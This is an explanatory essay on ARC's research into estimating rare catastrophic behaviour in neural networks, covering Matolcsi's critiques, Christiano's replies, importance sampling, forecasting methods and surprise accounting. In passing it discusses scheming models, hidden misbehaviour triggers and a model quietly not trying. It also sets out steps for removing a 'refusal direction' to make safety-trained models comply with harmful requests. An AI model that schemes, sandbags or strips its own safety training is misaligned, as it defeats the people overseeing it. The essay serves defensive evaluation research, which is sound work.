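ARC's plan at the time was to score explanations by how well they covered what was important, without setting a cutoff, and to let a search improve the score within a fixed computing budget. Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to write such a score. His example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without any theory that connects the two. A score that rewards deeper explanations would also reward rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model never learned. The search might use up its whole budget on such discoveries before reaching anything to do with deception. But the score has to reward some depth,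 or the search would never break down "behaves well in tests" into "wants power" and "expects good behaviour in tests to help it get power".

One reader replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. It memorizes "Barack Obama" and finds general rules for other things, without anyone specifying which facts to memorize. But training selects for whatever improves performance, and a scheming model may perform no better than an honest one. A search for explanations would have to cover scheming even though it doesn't affect performance, while ignoring countless other things that don't affect it either.

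Matolcsi's next objection concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining probably takes up most of the computation in training, and it comes before anyone has trained the model to do a particular job. Since ARC wants to build the explanation alongside the model, it has to start during pretraining, without knowing which behaviours will matter later. ARC proposed explaining why the model predicts text well, in terms general enough that later training could adapt the explanation as it adapts the model. Matolcsi accepted that this was possible in theory but found it "very daunting". In practice, a company might also keep building on an old model whose pretraining ARC never observed, and ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new one from scratch.

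Someone with a complete explanation of the network would still know little about the inputs it will receive. Matolcsi imagines an AI that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three together is (2/10,000)^3, or 8 × 10^-12. If the same two prompts have all three, the probability is 25 million times higher. Such a correlation comes from the people who write prompts, and the network may not represent it.

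ARC usually responded that a method only has to estimate such probabilities "as well as the model does". Matolcsi thought this reasonable for catching a scheming model but useless for predicting ordinary malfunctions, since a model generally has no information about how often something will trigger one. He also found the standard unclear. It might refer to expectations implicit in the weights, which he couldn't define after a year of trying, or to the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own signal for a coup. Extracting that probability is much like getting a model to reveal any other belief it is hiding, and Matolcsi didn't see how passing distributions through layers would help.

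### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered these objections in 2026, after returning to ARC, and agreed that the position Matolcsi criticised had been worrying. ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. If the value of a queen can be inexplicable, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" can't be too.

ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, which rules out accepting brute facts except where data come from an unknown source outside the computation. Suppose a chess model is 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent once it has lost its queen. An estimator should be able to derive that figure from how the game and the players work, more accurately than by having them play.

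Christiano also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. ARC used to imagine an estimator G(X | π), which takes a quantity X and an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation available. The explanation π describes the structure the network has learned and is the same for every X. It leaves out the endless unstructured detail, and the estimator works through more of that detail as m increases.

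An example in *Competing with sampling* shows what belongs in an explanation. A circuit takes 100 input bits, and a crude analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time. The true figure is 49%, and sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. Only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, because that is structure. It shouldn't include the 49%, which is an accident that the estimator can find by checking the 1,024 combinations.

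For a network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes for a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that can answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out might need another n bits of advice. The search would build this explanation throughout training to make sense of the model itself. Matolcsi's objection about pretraining therefore describes what the plan already involves, but the task is no less daunting.

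Christiano acknowledged that the budget problem returns with real data, because someone has to decide which facts about the world to include. He proposes learning them much as the model does, by reducing prediction error, and aiming for roughly the facts that the model has learned. The estimator would take these facts as given and derive the model's behaviour from them. They would include facts about tools, such as that a calculator is accurate.

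He proposes to separate harmless brute facts from dangerous ones by preferring simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, since it takes up a tiny part of the model's parameters, but "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. That claim could be a brute fact about the data if someone had removed every example on which the model misbehaved, but no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis when simpler facts were enough.

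*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds a reason for treating the world and the model differently. Training has optimised the model to look good to its developers and may have taught it to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the mix of homework and relationship questions that people send to a chatbot. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the inputs by counting samples, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean. The estimator uses the samples to estimate the mean, then calculates the model's average output over the whole curve. Its error shrinks at the same rate as ordinary sampling's but starts lower. A similar method might handle the three properties of prompts by measuring how they vary together, although a correlation between very rare properties would still take a lot of data to measure.

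Christiano fully conceded one of Matolcsi's points, that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, explaining the first won't settle whether the second is safe. ARC doesn't promise that it will.

The new position is much clearer than the one Matolcsi attacked. It is also easier to prove wrong, because ARC can't excuse a failure to explain a purely computational system by calling the system's behaviour an empirical regularity. The replies describe what an explanation should do, but ARC can't yet produce one even for the tiny trained networks in its AlgZoo collection. Christiano wrote that the changes make the agenda "look a lot more ambitious" and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps.

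### What remains of "less"

ARC's researchers have come much closer to concluding that they need to explain the whole network. In ARC's 2022 essay, Christiano described finding explanations of particular behaviours as a relatively unambitious goal for interpretability. Even then, he expected that whatever blocked ARC's plan would probably block mechanistic interpretability too. He also considered whether ARC was playing a "shell game" by hiding the whole difficulty of alignment inside the task of finding explanations. His main defence was that this task would at least be a well-defined search.

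ARC narrowed its aim to catastrophic behaviour in 2024 and widened it again in 2025. *Competing with sampling* made completeness part of the standard. If an estimator is given an explanation and still does worse than random sampling, the explanation must have left out some of the structure. Hilton was blunter in a talk that autumn, saying that for a trained model "you actually have to find all that structure and exploit it".

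In the discussion of *Returning to ARC* in 2026, a reader suggested starting with small models and dropping unnecessary detail as the models grew. Christiano answered that ARC wants "an exhaustive fine-grained understanding, not just a rough approximation". He doesn't expect ARC ever to drop the detail. ARC would handle larger models with more computation, and it is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. His only qualification concerned unstructured detail, which a finite explanation can't list and the estimator has to compute. That qualification hardly makes the task easier than ambitious interpretability, since interpretability researchers don't try to explain accidents like the 49% either.

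ARC's explanations still don't have to be understandable to people. In the same discussion, someone asked what ARC's explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano said that it should predict how often the program wins, help to find positions that defeat it, and reveal when the program has stopped playing to win. It would "definitely not" let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person. If the program wasn't trying, that would show up only as a lower estimated chance of winning in those games, and a person who wanted to know why would have to find out some other way.

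## The case that skilled sampling needs little knowledge of internals

ARC wants an exhaustive understanding because its estimators deduce probabilities from a network's structure. Sampling doesn't require understanding that structure, because running the network produces the outputs directly. Layer-by-layer estimation fails on ARC's two-layer network, but sampling works because the network outputs 1 on every run. Sampling also handles gates that share an input bit, because every run automatically includes the dependence between them.

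Sampling tends to miss rare events, and physicists and engineers have spent decades developing methods to solve this problem. They can estimate how often a neutron crosses a thick reactor shield, or how often a river will overflow, without modeling every atom or raindrop. Their methods require some knowledge of the system, but much less than a complete explanation would require.

### Drawing from an altered distribution

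Importance sampling estimates the probability of an event A under a distribution p by drawing from another distribution q, which makes A common. Each draw that lands in A counts with weight p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

Pr[A] ≈ (1/N) Σ 1_A(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with x₁, …, x_N drawn from q.

Here 1_A(x) is 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. If q makes an outcome a thousand times likelier than p does, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average, provided q gives some probability to every outcome in A that p allows. The error of a single estimate depends on q. The ideal q is p restricted to A. Every weight would then equal Pr[A], so one draw would give the exact answer, but computing the weight would require already knowing Pr[A].

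For example, let Z follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that Z exceeds 5 is 2.87 × 10^-7. A researcher who makes 10,000 random draws sees no such value 99.7% of the time, and the relative error of the estimate is about 1,900%. A researcher who knows only roughly where the event lies can instead draw from q, a bell curve of the same width centred at 5. About half of these draws exceed 5, and each such draw x counts with weight e^(12.5 − 5x), which is at most 3.7 × 10^-6. With 10,000 draws, the relative error falls to about 2.4%, which sampling Z directly would need some 6 billion draws to match.

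### A second region that nobody sampled

Suppose the event is now "Z > 5 or Z < −5", which has twice the probability, 5.73 × 10^-7. If the researcher keeps the bell curve centred at 5, the estimate is still about 2.87 × 10^-7, half the true value, and the apparent error is still 2.4%. A draw from that curve falls below −5 with a probability of about 8 × 10^-24, so in practice none of the 10,000 draws will land there.

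The estimate is still right on average, but this is useless in practice. About once in 10^19 repetitions, a draw falls below −5, and its weight is so large that the estimated "probability" is in the trillions. These rare, impossible estimates bring the average up to the correct value.

The problem can't be detected from the draws alone. A common check, the effective sample size, measures how evenly the weight is spread over the draws. It looks equally good for both events because the same draws count toward each. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this can happen with language models. If the draws miss some of the ways an event can occur, the effective sample size can stay high even when the true error is arbitrarily large.

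The problem is easy to fix once someone knows about the second region. Drawing half the samples from a bell curve centred at −5 brings the error for the whole event back to about 2.4%. Importance sampling therefore needs a kind of completeness too, because q has to cover every region that holds much of the event's probability. But nobody has to explain the mechanisms, which may number in the thousands, that lead to a region.

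### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting is a way to reach a rare event without choosing q in advance. Physicists developed it around 1950 to estimate how many neutrons get through thick shielding. Suppose a shield lets through one neutron in a billion, and researchers divide it into nine layers, each of which stops 90% of the neutrons that reach it. They simulate 1,000 neutrons, and about 100 cross the first layer. They copy the survivors until they have 1,000 again, send those into the second layer, and repeat this for the remaining layers. The estimated probability of crossing the whole shield is the product of the nine fractions that survive. If the copies behave independently, its relative error is around 30%. Direct simulation would need more than 10 billion neutrons to match that error.

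Subset simulation applies the same idea to problems that don't unfold in time. It scores each sample by how close it is to the event and keeps, say, the top tenth. It then makes small random changes to those samples, rejects any change that takes a score below the top-tenth cutoff, and repeats with a higher cutoff.

Both methods need a score that rises as the event gets closer. For neutrons, the score is depth in the shield. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a similarly convenient score, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), to estimate how often a prompt makes a language model write an extremely long answer. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 runs and no access to any model's internals.

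An estimator could hardly use less knowledge of a network than this, but the example is favourable because a long answer is visibly closer to the event than a short one, and sabotage has no comparable scale. The prompts were also artificial strings generated from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

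*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the score matters. The method pauses a model partway through writing and groups the unfinished texts by a score for how likely each seems to lead to the event. It then copies texts in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the texts' weights so that the estimate is right on average however they are grouped.

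One test of the method used a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts for one prompt. With 14,336 samples per estimate, random grouping returned zero about 91% of the time. Grouping texts by how toxic they already were was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, probably because the opening of a story reveals little about how it will end. The best version grouped texts by the model's internal activations early in the story and by toxicity later, and it was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. An algorithm clustered the activations, so this modest gain required access to the internals but nobody had to interpret them.

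### Altering a path and extending a tail

Chemists use transition path sampling to study rare rearrangements of molecules. They begin with one simulated path from the starting state to the end state. They alter it at a random point, simulate a new path from there, and accept or reject the result by a rule that preserves the true distribution of such paths. They have to define the two states and find a first path between them, but they don't need to know which route most paths take.

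In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to a story-writing model with 8 million parameters. They cut a text at a random point and have the model write a new ending, with a bias towards texts that are hard to read or to which the model assigns low probability. They then combine runs with different bias strengths and correct for the bias. The method needs a score to supply the bias, and changing one text at a time may never reach a very different group of bad outputs. When Yang and colleagues tested it on events with known probabilities, it recorded no hits for events with probabilities below about 10^-5.

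Extreme value theory requires even less knowledge of the system. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three families of distributions. A hydrologist can fit such a distribution to a century of river levels and extend it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, without modelling the rain. The estimate assumes that the causes of the recorded floods will also produce the larger ones. If a flood could also come from a dam bursting upstream, and no dam burst during that century, the records contain no information about that kind of flood.

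### Backup systems that fail together

Reactor engineers often can't run their system until it fails, so they calculate its risk of failure from how often its parts fail. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But a shared manufacturing defect, a maintenance mistake or a flooded room may disable both pumps at once.

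If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability of losing both is

0.1 × 10^-3 + (0.9 × 10^-3)² ≈ 10^-4 + 8 × 10^-7 ≈ 10^-4.

The result is about a hundred times higher than the independent estimate, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes. A third identical pump would lower the independent estimate to one in a billion but leave the real figure near one in 10,000 if the same causes disabled all three.

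Engineers call this common-cause failure. They can estimate the fraction of failures with a shared cause from records at many similar plants, without tracing the physics of every bolt. Using this one estimate corrects most of the error, which suggests that a rough allowance for dependence can replace a lot of detail. Developers of a new network usually have no comparable record, especially for a failure that nobody has seen. They would have to find the shared causes inside the network or run it often enough to see parts fail together.

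### Forecasting from a few hundred queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to predict how a model will behave over many more queries than they tested. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. Even a query that the model almost always refuses can have a small but nonzero p, so a set of queries that produced no bad answers still contains information about risk.

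They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, they expect a nearly straight-line relation:

log(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. With 1,000 test queries, those ten points run from about the top 1% to the top 0.1%. A forecast for 90,000 queries extends the line to about the top 0.001%.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

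The extreme-value forecasts, which extrapolated from the top ten scores, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they might lead developers to release a model.

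A smaller experiment was more realistic, because it counted any answer that included a key ingredient or step. It used 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 answers sampled for each. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. In another test, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job. They then forecast how likely the worst of these prompts was to make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

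None of this requires knowing how the model works, but future queries must resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study cases where they differ. The forum post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* points out that the straight line may reflect the mix of prompts in the dataset more than the range of answers a model gives in one situation. If so, a forecast might not carry over to a different mix of prompts.

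### Steering a model towards harmful answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single query. They first show why checking one answer per query isn't enough. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email to obtain someone's banking details. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

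To make harmful answers more common, the researchers build an unsafe version of the same model:

1. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and record its activations.
2. They subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This gives a "refusal direction", a pattern of activation associated with refusing.
3. They partly remove this direction while the model writes, which makes it likelier to comply.
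4. They sample answers from the altered model, have another model judge which are harmful, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it.

Removing too much of the direction would make harmful answers common but unlike the original model's, so the weights would vary widely. The researchers therefore use a tenth of the requests to set the strength of the change automatically. They also mix in the original model's token probabilities, or switch back to that model after the first few tokens.

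The estimates roughly match those from random sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 10^-4. A set of 500 random samples would include an event that rare only about 5% of the time.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest answers. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 random samples per request and left out requests where none of those samples was harmful. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 10^-4, 10,000 samples will include none 37% of the time. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, which no practical amount of random sampling could confirm.

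Angell and colleagues use the model's internals, but very little of what they use explains the model. A person can say roughly what the refusal direction does, but it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. A poor choice of direction doesn't bias the weighted average, but it can send most of the samples to one group of harmful answers and leave another group unseen.

Liu and colleagues found this effect when they applied the steering method to their story-writing model. They first set it up to estimate how often a story scored above 5 for toxicity, and the estimate was within about 3% of the reference value. When they reused the same samples with a cutoff of 3, the estimate was 1.21 × 10^-4, while the reference value was 2.89 × 10^-4. The steered model had rarely written stories that scored between 3 and 5, which account for much of the probability of scoring above 3. Their own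 method, which groups and copies unfinished texts from the original model, gave about 2.9 × 10^-4 with most of the groupings they tried.

Yang and colleagues have estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered model instead of steering it. They adjust a copy's weights to make the event common, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They tested this on 319 events, most of which were a particular token appearing in a short text, and could check probabilities as low as 10^-9. For the rarest events in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 when using 128 samples after training. With training included, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events between 10^-8 and 10^-7.

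The training needs a signal that points towards the event, though not an example of it. For a token, the signal is the probability the model gives that token at each step. For an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes a database, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, which is necessary for the event but not sufficient. A signal that is too broad wastes samples, but one that is too narrow is worse, because the copy may learn one way of causing the event and stop producing the others. Someone therefore has to know enough about the failure to name a condition that all its important forms share.

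### A failure behind a narrow trigger

Suppose a network behaves well unless its input contains a trigger that appears in one query in ten million. A forecast based on 1,000 queries would almost certainly include no triggers, since the chance of including even one is about 1 in 10,000. The ten highest scores would come from ordinary queries, and extrapolating from them would only predict behaviour on more ordinary queries. A billion real queries would contain about a hundred triggers, and the forecast would miss the resulting failures because they have a different cause from anything in the sample.

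Angell and colleagues' method has a different limitation, because it holds the query fixed and varies the answer. If none of the 313 requests contains the trigger, the estimates for all of them could be tiny and correct, yet the model could still be dangerous on queries nobody tested. The query can matter a lot even without a deliberate trigger. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million times, but 19% of the time for one ordinary rewording of that request.

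To cover triggers, importance sampling also has to vary the inputs and find some that produce the rare output. Such methods were more accurate than activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's comparison on small transformer language models. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that for the rarest targets, the search often finds no triggering input and the estimate falls to zero. If the trigger is an input whose hash begins with a hundred zeros, no known search would find such an input.

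Splitting doesn't solve the hash problem, even with a perfect score. Suppose researchers could count the zeros at the start of each hash and raised the cutoff one zero at a time. They would still have to alter the surviving inputs without losing the zeros already gained. Any change to an input scrambles its whole hash, so at 30 zeros, only about one change in a billion would keep them all.

For less extreme triggers, a little knowledge of internals could help a lot. In Hilton's example, a model checks three details of a document before it misbehaves. Suppose each check passes independently one time in a thousand, so all three pass one time in a billion. The model's answers look the same whether none or two of the checks have passed, so splitting can't use a score based on answers to select documents that are closer to triggering the misbehavior. But if researchers knew which activations recorded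 the checks, they could collect documents that passed one, then alter those until some passed a second, and then a third. Each stage would take thousands of runs, compared with a billion in all for random sampling, provided researchers could change one detail without spoiling the others.

The sampler's designers would need to know about only three activations, which is far from an explanation of the whole network. But they would have to find those three before seeing the model misbehave. If they didn't, the sampler would almost certainly return zero, as it would for a network with no trigger.

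## How understanding can be measured without a human reader

Whether rare-output estimation needs less understanding than interpretability depends partly on how one measures understanding. A person's sense of whether an explanation makes sense is no help when only an algorithm will read it, so ARC judges such explanations by numbers. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), which introduces a collection of tiny trained networks, describes two measures. The first compares the accuracy of the estimate an explanation yields with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, counts in bits how much of a network's behaviour still looks like coincidence after the explanation.

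ARC thinks fully understanding a network, by the standard of surprise accounting, is harder than matching random sampling. Even matching sampling would be a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection, which have at most 1,408 parameters. ARC focuses on accuracy because it is easier to work with and matters more for applications such as low-probability estimation.

### Counting surprise in bits

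The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws of nature. Surprise accounting turns a similar idea into arithmetic. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) scores an explanation by the formula

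total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences it relies on, which are facts about the network that could have been otherwise and that nobody has a reason for. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour remains for someone who accepts the explanation. A good explanation makes the sum of the two small. A vague explanation relies on few coincidences but leaves a lot unexplained, while a list of every case leaves little unexplained but relies on many coincidences.

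### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs in pairs through four gates, then two, then one. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is. Some connections contain a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. A final OR gate joins the two halves. The gates and NOTs look randomly arranged, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

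Eight binary inputs have 2^8, or 256, combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise.

The easiest thing to notice is that the last gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could just as easily have been an AND. If the two halves behave like independent coin flips, an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Each TRUE then carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, so all 256 carry 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

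The NOTs also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which gives 15 pairs, including the pair that enters the final gate. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT. In the other seven pairs, both have one or neither does. Each pair had an even chance of breaking the pattern, so noticing it adds 15 bits.

This pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. The signals entering the first gates are exact opposites of their counterparts, a correlation of −1. Since nobody has yet found a pattern in the gates, the explanation treats each one as an AND or an OR at random. The opposition remains if two counterpart gates are of different types and disappears on average if they are the same type. The correlation therefore halves at each layer and is −1/8 at the final gate. The chance of a TRUE output rises from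 75% to 78.125%, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits. Adding the 16 bits for the explanation gives a total of 107.17 bits. Including the NOT pattern lengthened the explanation by 15 bits and reduced the surprise by 15.08 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes another 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", we can show gate by gate that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half therefore always outputs TRUE, so the final OR gate does too, and no surprise remains.

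| Patterns used | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR gate, NOTs, and AND/OR pairs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC hopes that gradient descent can find explanations by minimising total surprise, and the table shows one way this could fail. The NOT pattern makes up 15 of the final 23 bits, but on its own it improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A search guided by the score might discard it before finding the gate pattern that makes it valuable.

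### Why 23 bits is about right

ARC has good reason to think that nobody will find a much better explanation, because it built the circuit. It chose the top half at random, so any pattern in it would be a fluke. It then copied and negated the top half to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. Building the rest of the circuit this way fixed 23 choices that would otherwise have been random, and a randomly assembled circuit would match all of them about once in 8.4 million tries (2^23). The construction therefore put 23 bits of selection into the circuit, which is as many as the explanation accounts for.

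The total can be slightly lower, though, because the bottom half only has to be TRUE whenever the top half is FALSE. It doesn't have to be the exact opposite. For example, "A or B" and "(not A) or (not B)" aren't opposites, but at least one of them is always TRUE. Three of the four combinations of AND and OR work for each pair of counterpart gates, so checking a pair takes only 0.415 bits instead of 1, and the total falls to about 19 bits. The amount of selection that went into a system is a sensible target for an explanation, but it isn't a strict minimum, because there may have been more selection than the behaviour required.

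ARC uses this target to define full understanding. An explanation gives full understanding if the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation used to select the model. For instance, picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits. Training applies far more, but never more than the bits needed to store the weights.

This upper limit usually prevents brute force from counting as understanding. ARC explained one ten-parameter network by checking each region of the input space in turn. The explanation involved about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks plausibly meets the standard. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with a network's depth, so in a much deeper network the same method would involve more bits of surprise than the weights contain.

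### When a lookup table is good enough

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits. A random guesser would get them all right with probability 2^-1000, so selecting a network that does so also takes about 1,000 bits. The table provides full understanding, because the answers have no deeper pattern to find.

If the questions had asked which of two numbers is larger, the table would still take 1,000 bits, but an account of how the network compares numbers might take far fewer. The table would then no longer be good enough. This fits most people's intuition that a network's ability to do arithmetic should have a deeper explanation, while its recall of a particular phone number needs none.

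A table doesn't help with the Boolean circuit, because listing its 256 outputs takes 256 bits, the same as having no explanation. The table only moves the surprise from what the explanation leaves unexplained to the explanation itself.

One reader of ARC's post thought surprise accounting sounded like the minimum description length principle, a rule in statistics that favours the shortest description of a set of data. ARC replied that the two solve different problems. The shortest description of 256 TRUEs is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit describes the outputs perfectly but doesn't explain why the original 15-gate circuit produces them, which surprise accounting requires.

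Another reader asked why noticing the final OR gate should count as exactly 1 bit. The figure comes from treating AND and OR as the only alternatives, each equally likely. If all 16 possible two-input gates had been equally likely, the same observation would have counted as 4 bits. ARC agreed that its choice was somewhat arbitrary and said that the problem was an obstacle to a formal theory. It had not solved the core of the problem when it replied.

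A natural comparison for a trained network would be the random weights it had before training, but it is hard to say how many bits of optimisation training applied. Even for a network with ten parameters, ARC offers only a plausible match. Whether a large network had been fully understood would be a matter of judgement.

### Matching a random sampler

Accuracy is easier to measure, and the matching sampling principle gives the level to expect. Let M be a network's architecture and θ its parameters, so that M_θ is the complete network, including any catastrophe detector. We want to estimate its average output over random inputs x. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, that average is the probability of a catastrophe. G_M is an estimator for networks with this architecture, π is the advice it receives, and ε sets the acceptable error.

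In its simplest form, *Competing with sampling* states the principle as follows. For every architecture M there is an estimator G_M, and for every θ there is advice π no longer than order |θ|, such that for every ε > 0 the estimate G_M(θ, π, ε):

- takes no more time than order 1/ε² forward passes, or runs of the network
- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output
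- is mechanistic.

"Order" here means up to a constant factor. A random sampler that runs the network 1/ε² times has an average squared error of ε² times the variance, so under the principle the estimator must do at least as well in roughly the same time. With ε = 0.01, the budget is about 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25 and the error can be at most half a percentage point.

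ARC limits the advice's length because it wants to learn the advice alongside the network, using a similar amount of compute. ARC also argues that it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain far more structure than its own size. But length alone is a poor measure of structure. A record of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself, yet the word "random" covers everything important about it. Computer scientists use "sophistication" to mean the length of the description that remains after leaving out such accidental detail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses this idea as a guide to what the advice should contain.

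The principle is hard to satisfy for the Boolean circuit. The circuit's output is always 1, so the variance is zero and a sampler gets the right average from a single run. To match sampling, the estimator must therefore make no error. The explanation based on the final OR gate gives an estimate of 0.75, and adding the NOT pattern raises it to 0.781. Both explanations count as partial progress under surprise accounting, but neither matches sampling. To return exactly 1, the estimator needs an explanation that covers every case, or enough time to check all 256 inputs.

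### Advice that contains the answer

As stated so far, the principle has a loophole. The advice could be the correct average, which the estimator would copy. That would be short, fast and perfectly accurate, but would involve no understanding of the network.

ARC's solution is to ask many questions and to fix the advice before choosing one. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the usual x. For example, c might describe the job an AI model is doing, and x the particular request. The estimator has to give the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and its error must satisfy

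E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

where E_c and E_x are averages over contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. The limits on time and length stay the same. This is the main form of the principle.

A table with one answer per context would soon exceed the advice's length limit, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* (2026), an introduction for non-specialists, points out. If it takes 100 bits to specify a context, there are about 10^30 contexts. The estimator has to be accurate only on average over contexts, because a single context might encode a complicated program, which advice written before anyone chose that program couldn't explain.

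Random contexts don't prevent every shortcut. If a network outputs 1 in every context, the advice "always 1" is both short and correct. ARC would reject it for giving no structural reason, but that relies on requiring the estimate to be mechanistic, a term ARC hasn't formally defined. The principle also doesn't require the estimator to check whether its advice is true. Surprise accounting handles this case better, because asserting that the Boolean circuit always outputs TRUE would still count as 256 bits of surprise. The difference matters for safety because "this model never causes a catastrophe" is equally short advice.

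### Advice that someone can find

The main form requires only that good advice exists. Developers would also have to find it, and the "train and explain" form adds this requirement. While a training algorithm T produces the parameters θ from a random seed, an explaining algorithm E builds the advice π using a similar amount of compute. The estimator must then match sampling on average over both contexts and seeds. Averaging over seeds also makes the test fairer, because an estimate for a single network could be close by luck.

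The main form is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power, so T can choose the worst possible parameters and E can choose the most helpful advice. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's research, also lists an easier setting, in which the network or other problem is random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an ARC result in this setting, but a random network needs no advice.

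The conjecture covers much more than neural networks. If M is a universal computer, θ can be any program, as long as M stops it after a fixed number of steps, such as a million. The conjecture then implies that a single estimator, with the right advice, could match sampling on every such program. According to Hilton, the evidence for the train-and-explain form consists mainly of examples where it seems to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning.

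### From matching to beating

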